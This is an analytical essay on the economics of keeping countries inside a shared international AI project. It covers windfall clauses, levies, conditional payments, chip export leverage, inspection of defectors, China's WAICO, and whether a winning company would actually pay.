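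Shared regional centres might be a compromise. Guterres lists them among the possible ways to build capacity, along with fellowships and computing credits. Several countries could help run a centre and train their people there, and any country that left the project would lose its share of the computing power. Each would have more control than an ordinary customer, but less reason to leave on its own than if it had its own data centre. But the countries sharing a centre could leave together, and the host could try to keep the building and the chips.

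## Where the money would come from and whether it is enough

The three states in the earlier example produce 1,000 together and need 1,200 to stay. Suppose their project put a 20% levy on its own profits and paid the 200 to the members that seemed most likely to leave. The members would still have only 1,000 between them, and some pair could still do better by leaving. If the 200 went to the rest of the world instead, the members would have 800 and the shortfall would double to 400. A levy on the shared project alone cannot help, but one that rival projects also have to pay can, because defectors then keep less.

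### Money from inside and outside the project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an AI project founded by treaty and open to many countries. The money would come from the project itself, which would have a built-in mechanism for sharing its gains fairly among its members. This could settle disputes over shares if the project produces enough for everyone, but no formula will satisfy the members if they need 1,200 in total and the project produces only 1,000.

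Having one member pay the others from its ordinary budget doesn't help much. If A raised B's and C's shares from 333 to 400 each, A would have 200 left and would gain by leaving with either of them. A would pay this willingly only if it got something from the project that isn't counted in the 1,000, such as greater military security.

A developer's profits count as outside money if the states never expected to divide them. Suppose a chipmaker earns 500 from customers around the world and pledges 40% of it to the three states, which supplies the missing 200. Some of this may still be money that a member would have collected in tax. If A taxes the chipmaker at 21%, the American federal rate, and lets it deduct the whole gift, A loses 42 in revenue and only 158 is new money for the group. The more easily A could have taxed the profits itself, the more it will see the pledge as a gift of its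 own money.

A shared project that took over the whole industry would leave private developers with few windfall profits. Under Forethought's design, members ban the training of frontier models outside the project, so independent laboratories in those countries would be unlikely to earn a windfall. Chipmakers, data-centre operators and companies that use AI could still contribute. A windfall clause therefore fits best with a looser project, in which developers stay private and governments share only some of the work.

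The other possible payer is an outsider that gains from stability. Suppose a split would add ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost twenty other countries 5,000 in total. Preventing the split is worth 500 to them, so together they would gain by paying a subsidy of 200. But each country's share of the benefit is only 25, so none would pay the 200 alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. The richest outsiders are also the ones the project would most want as members, and once they joined, their money would no longer come from outside.

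### When a split is dangerous

States may also stay because they are afraid of what a split would cause. Suppose it carries a 25% chance that everyone loses everything. A pair that could otherwise produce 800 now expects only 600. The three states need 900 in total, and the project can pay that itself with 100 to spare. If *r* is the extra chance of losing everything, the subsidy needed is

$$\max\big(0,\ 1200(1-r)-1000\big)$$

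which falls to zero once *r* reaches one-sixth, or about 17%. Below that level, each percentage point of danger saves the subsidizer 12. If safety research persuaded the states that the risk was 15% instead of 5%, the subsidy would fall from 140 to 20. Good evidence about the danger might therefore be a better purchase than a larger transfer.

This works only if the states believe the danger comes from splitting up. If the shared project has the same 25% chance of disaster, its expected output drops to 750 and the shortfall is 150. A breakaway pair may also trust its own engineers more than anyone else does. Fear of a split keeps a state loyal only while it expects the others to stay loyal. If A thinks B and C are about to leave together, it faces the danger whatever it does and would rather be one of the two that leave. Fear of disaster fails to stop the race in Tan's model for a similar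 reason.

### What each source could raise

Nvidia would owe a little under $2 billion a year under the 2020 windfall clause if its latest profits continued. Adding the other technology giants would not raise much more. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* puts the combined operating profit of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX at about $182 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters, plus Nvidia's annual rate of $315 billion, come to a little over $1 trillion. Even if all eight were treated as one company, they would owe only about $9 billion a year. They would owe less as separate signatories, because roughly the first $120 billion of each company's profit would be exempt.

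Four of these companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft) expect to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate, they would invest $9 billion in less than five days.

The table compares the possible sources of money with what governments and companies are putting into AI themselves. The "after a windfall" column uses the 2020 proposal's example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060.

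| Source or comparison | Now | After a windfall |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | $2 billion a year from Nvidia; at most $9 billion from eight companies | $488 billion a year |
| Equal Right's levy on AI revenue | Tens of billions a year | At least $500 billion a year |
| 5% a year of Anthropic's planned fund and the OpenAI Foundation's stake | About $12 billion a year | About $115 billion a year if the shares rose tenfold |
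| Gates Foundation's AI programme | $0.5 billion a year for two years | No link to AI profits |
| UN capacity fund | No known contributions; about $1 billion a year if it met its target | No link to AI profits |
| *For comparison:* Canadian and German support for LawZero | C$150 million and €100 million in total | – |
| *For comparison:* European and national funds available for robotics and industrial AI | Tens of billions in total | – |
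| *For comparison:* cost of a middle-power effort in those fields | Several hundred billion over several years | – |
| *For comparison:* investment by four American companies | $720–740 billion in 2026 | – |

After a windfall, a company with $5 trillion in profit would have at least that much revenue. Equal Right's levy would take 10% to 15% of that revenue, or at least $500 billion to $750 billion.

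The Gates Foundation has at least committed money, though not much. 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара* reports that in September 2026 it committed $1 billion over two years, most of it for education and health. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, acknowledged that this is a small part of what technology companies put into their commercial products.

Each of these sources could match Canada's and Germany's spending on LawZero, though the UN fund would first need to find donors. Only the revenue levy and the two shareholdings come near the amount European governments could put into robotics and industrial AI. No legislature has passed the levy, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised foreign governments anything.

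The companies also have less cash to spare than their profits suggest. According to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, the four big investors took in $498 billion from their operations in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other fixed assets. That left them about $1 billion, compared with $144 billion a year earlier. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

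A windfall clause counts profit, and accountants spread the cost of a data centre over several years, so a company can report a record profit and owe money under the clause in a year when it has no spare cash. It could still pay from its reserves or by borrowing. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months. But a company in a close race would be borrowing for the pledge and for chips at the same time.

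### What a state gives up by staying

Whether these sums are enough depends on what a state gives up by staying, which is its expected gain from a rival project. That may be far more than the rival project would cost. Suppose that several middle powers could spend $300 billion on a joint rival project with a 10% chance of producing AI worth $10 trillion to them. Their expected gain would be $1 trillion, or $700 billion after costs. If they accepted $300 billion to stay, the same amount they had planned to spend, they would be $400 billion worse off than if they left.

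The payment needed to keep a state in the shared project depends heavily on how likely the state thinks its own AI project is to succeed. At a 3% chance of success, its own project would only break even, so it would need no payment to give it up. At 5% it would need $200 billion, and at 20% it would need $1.7 trillion. Governments don't have good estimates of these chances, and those most eager to build their own AI are probably also the most confident. An outside payer could easily offer too little to a confident state and waste money on one that would have stayed anyway.

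Security and control can add more to the price than the expected profits do. If the same governments would pay $500 billion to avoid depending on foreign AI for their defence, the transfer has to rise from $700 billion to $1.2 trillion. Some governments may not accept any sum. France, for example, tested its own nuclear weapon in 1960 although it already had a powerful ally with a large arsenal. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some of AI's benefits with its competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. This would achieve little unless the competitors trusted the reassurance. Votes, inspections or a share in the technical controls might address these concerns for less money than a cash transfer, though the leading state would find them harder to give.

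The number of members matters too. Take a project with nine founders, as in Forethought's design, and suppose that any six of them could build something just as valuable without the other three. Every group of six must then receive the project's full value, which works out at one-sixth each. Nine members need nine-sixths, so the outside subsidy is half of everything the project produces. Bachrach and colleagues prove the general rule. If *n* equal members belong to a project and any *s* of them could produce its full value *V*, the cost of stability is

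$$\left(\frac{n}{s}-1\right)V$$

For a project worth $10 trillion with nine founders, any six of which could leave, the subsidy comes to $5 trillion. The rule applies where *s* is more than half of *n*, so that two full-scale rivals can't exist at once. In other cases the subsidy may be higher. Bachrach and colleagues show that when groups never produce more apart than together, the subsidy is at most √*n* − 1 times the project's value, or twice its value for nine members.

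The result would change if one founder were indispensable. If every possible rival needed Dutch lithography machines, for example, the project could hold together without any subsidy by giving all the gains to the Netherlands. The other eight founders would get none of the gains, but they could not do better by leaving, since no group could produce anything without the Netherlands.

### Payments by need and payments by capability

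Benefit-sharing funds mostly send money where people need it, while the ability to build a rival project depends on chips, engineers and capital. For instance, Gulf News reports that the white paper on AI philanthropy launched in New York in September 2026 recommends spending on local languages, technical skills and other work that is too early or too local for commercial investors. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a windfall should go to states in equal shares, by population, or to the poorest first. None of those rules would send the most money to the states with the best alternatives to the shared project.

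The seven middle powers that are trying to build sovereign AI systems, from Canada to the United Arab Emirates, have about 390 million people in total. If a global dividend split the $488 billion example payment equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, these seven countries would receive about $23 billion a year. For them to receive $100 billion a year, the fund would have to pay out more than $2 trillion a year. Even an enormous windfall could therefore be too small to keep these countries in a shared project.

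*International Agreements on AI Safety* likewise treats the sharing of AI resources as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront. That makes more sense for a safety treaty, which needs as many countries as possible to enforce its rules, than for preventing a rival frontier project, which only a few countries could start. Poorer countries matter if a rival needs their minerals, electricity or votes at the United Nations, and their loyalty would cost less than that of rich countries. But even if a fund won over every poorer country, a handful of rich members could still bring down the shared project by leaving.

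A fund that paid according to capability would reward states for becoming more threatening. In the three-state example, suppose each state could spend 20 to raise what any pair could produce from 800 to 900, without making the shared project more productive. Each would then need 450 instead of 400 to stay. A state that expected the fund to match its outside option would spend 20 to gain 50. The fund's bill would rise from 200 to 350, and the three states would have wasted 60 on capacity they never meant to use.

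The fund could avoid this by fixing each state's share according to the chips and researchers it had when it signed. But a state that later became much more capable for ordinary commercial reasons would then be underpaid and most tempted to leave. Donors may also have trouble explaining why their money should go to South Korea and France instead of Malawi.

### Payments before anyone has won

A windfall clause pays its largest sums after a developer has won, but states have to choose a project before then. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise could still help in the meantime, because just knowing that a clause exists might make international relations more stable. Dennis and colleagues think that a state that believed such a promise might gain more by cutting its own AI investment and waiting for its share than by joining a risky race.

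This is right in principle, since states choose based on what they expect, but the promise has to be much larger than a payment made today to have the same value. If a windfall has a 20% chance of happening, the clause must promise the three states 1,000 to be worth 200 to them. If they also have to wait ten years and discount future money at 5% a year, it must promise about 1,630. A rival that pays cash today can match either promise with 200.

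A windfall clause pays most if AI turns out to be extremely valuable, which is also when a state would most regret having stayed out of a rival project that succeeded. Fixed aid does not give this protection. A cautious government might therefore value a share in the windfall at more than its average payout, much as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim.

The distributor could try to get the money sooner by borrowing against the clause, but a lender would pay no more than the promise is worth today. By O'Keefe and colleagues' method, a 1% chance of the 2060 windfall is worth only $649 million, which would give seven middle powers little reason to stay in the project. A higher chance of a windfall would make the promise worth more, but it would also make the company less willing to sign. Lenders would probably want a further discount because no court has enforced a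 windfall clause.

Governments could guarantee the loan, as they do in effect for the vaccine alliance Gavi. The distributor could then borrow large sums at low interest without waiting for the windfall to become more likely. But if the windfall never came, the guarantors would have to repay the lenders. If they were members of the shared project, they would have funded their own subsidy and paid interest on it. The guarantee therefore solves the timing problem only if outsiders give it, and the question of which outsiders would pay remains.

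Borrowing against the shared project's own profits is worse. Suppose the project borrowed 200 now to keep its members and expected to produce its 1,000 in ten years. At 5% interest it would owe about 326 by then, leaving the members 674 to divide. The loan would keep them together at the start but give them a stronger reason to leave just before repayment was due.

Shares are a better way to pay early, because their price already includes investors' expectations of the company's future profits, including the chance of a windfall. A distributor that owned shares today could sell some each year. Anthropic's planned 5% and the OpenAI Foundation's stake are together worth about $230 billion at the valuations mentioned earlier. Spending both over ten years would provide $23 billion a year, even if the shares never rose. That is on the scale of what European governments could spend now, but well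 below what an optimistic group of middle powers might expect to gain from leaving the project.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could give the distributor bonds that convert into shares only once it earns windfall profits. This would protect existing shareholders for longer, but the distributor would have little to sell in the years when states were making up their minds.

Companies could also make early payments in computing power, though this would not necessarily be cheaper for them than paying cash. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), so every chip given to a member state would be one that a paying customer wanted.

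A fund that held AI shares could lose value suddenly. Chittum also reports that Alphabet lost $500 billion of its market value in one day that month. After a few such days, a fund that had promised fixed yearly payments to several governments might have to break its promises. The damage would be greater if the shares had fallen because a rival project was winning than if investors had lost faith in AI as a whole, since the rival would then look less attractive too.

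## Tying payments to staying in

A payment that a state receives whether it stays or leaves cannot affect its choice, however large it is. Suppose a country would gain $100 billion by leaving the shared project for a rival, and a global dividend will bring its people $300 billion over the coming decades either way. The country ends up with $300 billion if it stays and $400 billion if it leaves. Doubling the dividend raises these figures to $600 billion and $700 billion, so leaving still pays $100 billion more.

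Unconditional payments might make a country feel less need to gamble on a rival project, or they might make the rival project easier to afford. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so a subsidizer that wants to influence whether the country stays has to be able to stop paying if it leaves.

### The staying condition

Suppose now that a state that defects gains *D* once and loses all later payments. If it stays, it receives *t* a year, starting next year. It values money that arrives a year later at only δ times as much. Each year the payer keeps paying with probability *p*, and a payer that stops never starts again. The first payment is then worth δ*pt* to the state today, the second is worth (δ*p*)²*t*, and so on. Adding them all up, staying is at least as good as leaving when

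$$\frac{t\,\delta p}{1-\delta p}\ \ge\ D \qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad t\ \ge\ D\,\frac{1-\delta p}{\delta p}$$

The table gives the smallest sufficient payment when the gain from defecting is $100 billion and δ is 0.95.

| Chance each year that the payer continues | Average number of payments before it stops | Yearly payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No end | $5 billion |
| 95% | 19 | $11 billion |
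| 90% | 9 | $17 billion |
| 80% | 4 | $32 billion |
| 60% | 1.5 | $75 billion |

A payer with a 60% chance of continuing will make only one or two payments on average, so each has to be very large. The table shows how much smaller the payments can be when the payer is more reliable, and *Whether the winner would still pay* covers what determines *p*. Anthropic's planned fund and the OpenAI Foundation's stake could together provide about $23 billion a year for ten years. If that money continued indefinitely, it could keep two such states in the project at a *p* of 95%, but not even one at 80%. The group of middle powers that expected to gain $700 billion from its own project would need about $76 billion a year at 95%.

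A known end date makes it harder to keep a state in. If everyone knows that a perfectly reliable payer will stop after five years, the payments have to be $23 billion a year to outweigh, at the start, the $100 billion the state would gain by leaving. A year later the four remaining payments are worth only $82 billion, so the state takes the first payment and leaves. A capacity fund that plans to close once it has met its goals would have this problem. The payer could save a very large sum for the end, but that last payment would have to exceed $105 billion to hold the state through the final year, and the payer would be strongly tempted not to make it.

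The subsidizer also has to decide whose payments stop when a state leaves. In Bachrach and colleagues' model, the outside party pays only if nobody leaves, so C would lose its money if A and B left. Cutting off only the states that leave looks better. It would deter A and B just as well, because they would lose the same amount. Stopping everyone's payments would give members a reason to restrain one another, but any of them could then threaten to leave unless the others gave it part of their own money.

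### Sharing technology with a competitor that is behind

A leading state could share technology instead of paying cash. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency). The full text is a preliminary draft from 2022 marked not for citation, but the Centre for the Governance of AI has published an abstract with the main results. In the model, a leader and a laggard compete over a technology that can harm both of them. The laggard gives up research in one area, and in return the leader shares some of its knowledge from other areas. The pact holds without a court to enforce it because each side prefers keeping it to racing again. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly exchanged civilian nuclear help for restraint.

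Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, a leader and a laggard can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In an invented example of how this can happen, the laggard would gain 1,000 by winning the race, and the leader would lose 1,000 if that happened. Even if the laggard loses, its research brings ordinary benefits worth 20 more than the research costs. Each year of lead gives the leader technology worth 150 to the laggard. If the leader shares any of it, the leader loses 80% of what the laggard gains.

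| Leader is ahead by | Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard needs | Leader has to share | Cost of meeting the laggard's demand | Leader's expected loss from a race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 420 | 150 | 336 | 400 | Race: too little to share |
| 2 years | 20% | 220 | 300 | 176 | 200 | Bargain |
| 4 years | 5% | 70 | 600 | 56 | 50 | Race: leader won't share |

A laggard that is close behind thinks it could win and wants more than the leader can offer. If it is far behind, it would accept very little, but the leader isn't worried enough to give even that. Shared danger can make a bargain possible in the second case. If the leader would lose another 10 on average from accidents in the laggard's research, it would gain 60 from the bargain and give up 56.

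Stafford and Trager also find that sharing technology can work when the leader cannot credibly promise to pay cash. A laggard that takes cash and stops its research falls further behind every year, until it can no longer catch up and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so the bargain has the same weakness as the five-year payment plan. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to the leader that its threat to start racing again remains credible.

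This complicates the case for making members dependent on access that the project can withdraw. Dependence reduces what a state could gain by leaving, but it also makes it less risky for the leader to break its promise to pay. Suppose dependence lowered the gain from defecting from $100 billion to $60 billion, but also lowered the chance that the leader would keep paying from 95% to 60% a year. The payment needed to keep the state would rise from $11 billion to $45 billion. A state that can still leave may therefore be cheaper to keep, provided that the leader keeps paying because the state could leave.

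### Defecting in secret

Either side could cheat on such a bargain. The laggard could do forbidden research in secret, and the leader could hide discoveries it had agreed to share. According to *The IAEA Solution*, the bargain does not require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

The staying condition helps to explain why. A state that defects secretly keeps collecting payments until somebody notices, which makes cheating more attractive. But it still risks losing a long stream of payments. If inspectors have a chance *q* each year of discovering the defection before the next payment, and *x* stands for δ*p*, the yearly payment must be at least

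$$t=D\,\frac{(1-x)\,\big(1-x(1-q)\big)}{xq}$$

With the same $100 billion gain and a payer that continues with 95% probability, the payment needed to keep a state in is $10.8 billion a year if defection is certain to be detected. It rises to $11.9 billion if the chance of detection is 50%, $15 billion if it is 20% and $20.3 billion if it is 10%. So inspectors who miss the defection half the time are nearly as good as perfect ones. The calculation is rather pessimistic, because it assumes the defector gains the full $100 billion while hiding. A frontier AI project worth that much would be hard to hide because it would need so many chips and so much electricity.

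With these numbers, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% would save more than $8 billion a year in payments to a single state, so a subsidizer should probably spend some of its money on inspections.

The speed of detection also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms, each of which holds back because its rival would start racing if it detected cheating. But a firm that cheats gains a lasting lead before its rival finds out. If safety research allows firms to move at 40% of full speed and detection takes six months, the lead equals almost four months of work at full speed. If detection takes one month, the lead shrinks to about 18 days. The model therefore supports having outside evaluators work inside the companies and report on AI systems before their release. Such evaluators make restraint possible in more situations but don't guarantee it, because two firms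 that both expect a race will still race.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that when rival countries agree to hold back, monitoring must be strong enough to deter a secret advance, yet cost each country less than it gains from cooperating. Deterrence requires more monitoring as time passes, and the agreement breaks down once the cost exceeds either country's gain. This happens sooner when the rivals are closely matched. Cheaper monitoring, faster responses, and safety research that the agreement requires of both countries can postpone the breakdown.

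In that model, the countries' gains and monitoring costs stay fixed within each review period. An outside funder could change the result by paying for the inspectors. This might be easier to arrange than paying a competitor directly, since both sides would benefit from the inspections and neither would have money left over from the subsidy to spend on chips.

### Chips for Peace

A state that left could lose chips as well as cash. O'Keefe (2024), also the lead author of the 2020 windfall clause report, bases the plan in *Chips for Peace* on this idea. The United States and its democratic allies would lead the arrangement. Members would commit to regulating their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and stopping non-members from undermining the arrangement. Most states that accepted these terms could join.

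Countries that stood to gain most from AI would have to contribute to the benefit-sharing programmes. Recipients could choose from cheaper access to frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing power to run them, training and infrastructure, or cash. These benefits would partly compensate states for the costs of regulation. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced AI hardware and software.

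Each country would write the common safety standards into its own law. Experts from a central organisation would carry out inspections, and members would also assess one another. O'Keefe expects powerful members to use their intelligence services and diplomacy to catch and correct violations.

The threat is credible because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. It could also be much cheaper than a subsidy. In the earlier three-state example, any two states could produce 800 by leaving, which left the shared project 200 short. If losing chips cut this by one-sixth, to about 667, the states would need only 1,000 in total to stay, which the project could pay without a subsidy.

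But the threat of expulsion works best on countries that buy chips and worst on those that help make them. Expelling Kazakhstan would do the project little harm, while expelling the Netherlands would put its supply of lithography machines at risk. Expelling several of the middle powers with the best chance of building a rival would also hurt the project, so it would still need payments or votes to keep them in.

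O'Keefe acknowledges that China would seriously weaken the plan if it built an independent chip industry and did not join. Chinese chips could make expulsion tolerable even if they were worse than American ones. In the three-state example, a Chinese supplier that restored half of the lost output would bring the shortfall back to 100.

The plan also needs a large budget, and O'Keefe notes that arms control bodies have often struggled to get funding. A windfall clause or another outside source could help pay for the benefits, while export controls would provide most of the penalty for leaving.

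O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefits could make the agreement less stable, because a state might leave and keep the computing power or model weights it had received. The benefits have to strengthen the states that receive them but be of little use to a state that leaves. Access to models that stay on the supplier's servers comes closest to doing both. Dennis and colleagues similarly suggest tying access to AI's benefits to compliance with safety rules. A government might get monitored access to a non-public model in return for tightening its export controls and stopping companies on its territory from developing dangerous systems. The supplier could end this access within hours if the government broke its commitments.

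Access can also make a state less interested in building its own AI. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States help other countries get useful AI applications so that they want less frontier computing power of their own. If this lowered a state's gain from defecting from $100 billion to $80 billion, the payment needed to keep it would fall from $10.8 billion to $8.6 billion a year. But CNAS also wants the United States to keep building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards meant to keep them from overtaking the United States in computing power. The United States would find it harder to take back a data centre on a partner's territory than an account on an American server.

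The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wants Washington to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", countries that could side with either superpower. It also warns that overly strict controls would shut American companies out of foreign markets and slow AI development. Refusing to sell also hurts the seller, and the buyer knows it, which makes the threat to withhold chips less believable.

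### A rival that also pays

A state that leaves the shared project may lose its payments but receive others from a rival. The rival's payments add to the state's gain from defecting, so the reliability of the payers matters again. Suppose the rival has a 95% chance of continuing to pay each year and the project's payer has only a 60% chance. A promise of $1 a year is then worth about $9.26 from the rival and about $1.33 from the project's payer. To match the rival, the project has to offer roughly seven dollars for every dollar the rival offers.

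China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the clearest attempt so far to organise the other side. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. A year earlier, CNAS had included Brazil among the partners that Washington should court.

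Xinhua, China's state news agency, gives an official account in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body that aims to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, and is committed to "joint contribution for shared benefit". Xinhua mentions no payments to members and no penalty for also joining an American-led group.

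President Xi Jinping made the more specific offers the next day. Besides the 5,000 training places, he proposed cooperation on AI with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and the African Union, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The training offer is modest, since each country would get only fifty places if a hundred developing countries shared them equally.

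WAICO's main attraction may be political. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. António Guterres told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Cuba and Zambia made similar requests at the UN committee in November. These are only a few speakers, but they want influence and skills as much as money, and a dividend or windfall payment would provide only money.

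O'Keefe expected any American-led plan to compete with Chinese technology aid that came with fewer conditions. A government that can accept Chinese training and still join Pax Silica, as Kazakhstan did, has no more reason to be loyal to Beijing than before. But the Chinese offer also reduces what a state loses if Washington withdraws its own benefits. The draft letter instructing America's partners not to combine Pax Silica with conflicting initiatives was meant to make them choose. This demand keeps a state loyal only if the American benefits it would lose are worth more to it than what China offers.

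Competition between the United States and China helps poorer states bargain. *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* (2025) argues that the rivalry will probably give them more opportunities to obtain technology. A lasting deal between the two superpowers could have the opposite effect, because neither would need to trade as much technology for political support. A shared project that included both could therefore keep its poorer members with smaller payments, partly because they would have no other superpower to turn to. Poorer states would have good reason to ask for guaranteed benefits before such a deal, while both superpowers still wanted their support.

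The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, but it is unclear whether the dialogue will cover sharing AI's benefits with other countries. It is also unclear whether the White House accord of the same month, which includes safety controls and audits, contains a promise to share those benefits.

### Whether the conditions are coercive

Dennis and colleagues warn that a payer that can withdraw benefits can also use them to force unrelated concessions from weaker states. Conditions also weigh most heavily on poor countries. Losing $1 billion a year would take away a tenth of a $10 billion government budget, but only 0.1% of a $1 trillion budget. The threat is strongest against countries that could not build a rival project anyway. The penalty is even harder to justify if the money goes directly to people, because a family in the poorest tenth of the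 world might lose $420 a year over a decision by a government it never elected.

One defence of conditional payments is that they give a state an extra choice, since a country that declines the money and the conditions is no worse off than before the offer. This is a fair argument for new payments, but it doesn't justify cutting off chips that a country can already buy. It also becomes less convincing over time. Once hospitals and tax offices rely on a foreign model, withdrawing it does real damage, so making access conditional becomes a threat.

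O'Keefe replies that recipients should have a large part in designing the scheme. They would say which benefits they found attractive and help shape the whole agreement from the start. That would make their consent more meaningful, though a government in desperate need of electricity might still accept terms it disliked.

A fund could also make part of its payments unconditional, to cover basic needs, and tie only the rest to staying in. If a state would gain $100 billion by defecting, a 95% reliable payer could keep it in with $11 billion a year in conditional payments and add $4 billion a year in unconditional aid. The aid would not help keep the state in the project, so donors would have to give it purely to meet basic needs. The poorest countries would gain almost nothing from building a rival project, so nearly all their payments could be unconditional without weakening the shared one.

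The conditions could be narrow. A state might lose its payments for training a frontier model outside the project or hosting a rival's training runs, but not for buying Chinese software or voting against Washington at the United Nations. Payments could also continue for a while after a state left, to give it time to adjust. If they continued for two years, the yearly payment needed to keep it in would rise from $10.8 billion to $13.3 billion. That is a moderate price for protecting people from a sudden cut, and governments might join more readily if they knew they could leave in an orderly way.

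Someone also has to decide whether a state has defected. If the payer decides alone, a loyal state has to worry about losing its money after an unrelated quarrel. A 5% chance of this each year, on top of the 5% chance that the payer stops for other reasons, would raise the necessary annual payment from $10.8 billion to $16.6 billion. An independent panel that removed this risk would save the payer almost $6 billion a year per state.

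## Whether the winner would still pay

The payments needed to keep a state in a shared AI project fall sharply as the payer becomes more reliable. A company bound by a windfall clause is probably most reliable before it owes anything. If it signs early, it still needs staff, investors and friendly governments, and the promise costs it little. By the time it owes hundreds of billions of dollars, it may be the richest company in history, and states that gave up a rival project may have little left to threaten it with. Bova and colleagues find that firms would seldom want to withdraw, but they accept that a winner might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings.

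Suppose that a company owes *T*, that a court would make it pay with probability *π*, and that refusing would cost it *B* in lost goodwill, staff and business. A purely self-interested company pays only if

$$B \ \ge\ (1-\pi)\,T$$

If *π* is 80%, a company with Nvidia's hypothetical bill of $2 billion pays as long as refusing would cost it at least $400 million, which seems likely. A company that owed the $488 billion in the 2060 example would pay only if refusing cost it at least about $98 billion. If the company's power also reduced *π* to 50%, that threshold would rise to $244 billion. A company could therefore pay small sums for years and still refuse the first enormous one. O'Keefe and colleagues note that Google promised in 2004 to put about 1% of its equity and profits towards its charitable foundation and followed through the next year. Keeping a 1% promise is weak evidence that a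 company would honour a clause with a top rate of 50%.

### Refusing to pay

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company this rich could outspend its opponents in court, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcement, and making the company pay the distributor's legal fees. The distributor could also get access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in the lawsuit. This is sensible, but the company would have to hand over the AI during the dispute.

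The promise itself should be binding in the United States. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as setting up programmes, the clause is an ordinary contract. Even without such duties, many American courts enforce promises to charities. California and New York require that someone has acted on the promise, and a distributor could meet this requirement by preparing to spend the money or persuading other companies to sign.

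A state that gave up its own AI programme because of the promise would have relied on that promise far more than the distributor had. But the contract is between the company and the distributor, so the state might have no right to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting individuals challenge how a fund manages its money, but that would not help if the company refused to pay into the fund. A clause meant to stabilize a shared project should probably name the states as parties.

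Shareholders might also ask a court to stop the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues think a Delaware court would refuse, because stopping them would hurt a distributor that had done nothing wrong. They cite, among other cases, a dispute over the sale of the energy company El Paso to Kinder Morgan, in which the judge thought El Paso's shareholders had a good case but would not impose terms on Kinder Morgan that it had never accepted. In a takeover fight over the cosmetics company Revlon, however, a court blocked a bidder's contractual rights because the bidder had helped shut out a competitor. A distributor that the company owned or managed might struggle to present itself as an innocent outsider.

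### Paying less than the promise

The 2020 clause counts the profits of every subsidiary, so shifting income between them would not reduce the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a company that moved its profits to escape the debt could be guilty of fraudulent conveyance (transferring assets to cheat a creditor). Consolidated accounts would also reveal the profits of majority-owned subsidiaries. A joint venture is harder to deal with, because a signatory could place its best system in a new company, keep 49% and let its shareholders own the rest directly. The clause would need its own definition of control, and recipients abroad would need auditors with a right to inspect the accounts.

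Shareholders cannot cancel a contract by vote, but they can press the company to renegotiate it. Suppose the company owes $488 billion, a lawsuit would last eight years, and the distributor has an even chance of winning. If each year of delay reduces the money's value to the distributor by 5%, the lawsuit is worth about $162 billion to it today, ignoring interest and legal costs. An honest distributor might therefore accept $170 billion, and the recipients would lose almost two-thirds of what the company had promised them.

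If companies had some influence over the distributor, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, they could use that influence to get a cheap settlement. The clause could require the recipients' consent to any reduction in payments. That would protect states abroad from a distributor that was weak or friendly to the company, but it would make mistakes in the original contract harder to correct.

### A home government that wants the money

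The company's own government may be a bigger obstacle to payment than the company. Windfall clause payments are based on profit before tax, so a new tax would not reduce what the company owes. If a company earned $5 trillion and its government took 90% without allowing a deduction for the payment, the company would have $500 billion left to pay the $488 billion it owed. At 95%, it would have only $250 billion. The independent body proposed in 2020 could not make the government return the money.

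A government could also forbid the payments, perhaps by calling the recipients a security threat. American contract law generally excuses people from doing what has become illegal, so the company could keep the money without breaking its promise, and it might lobby for the ban.

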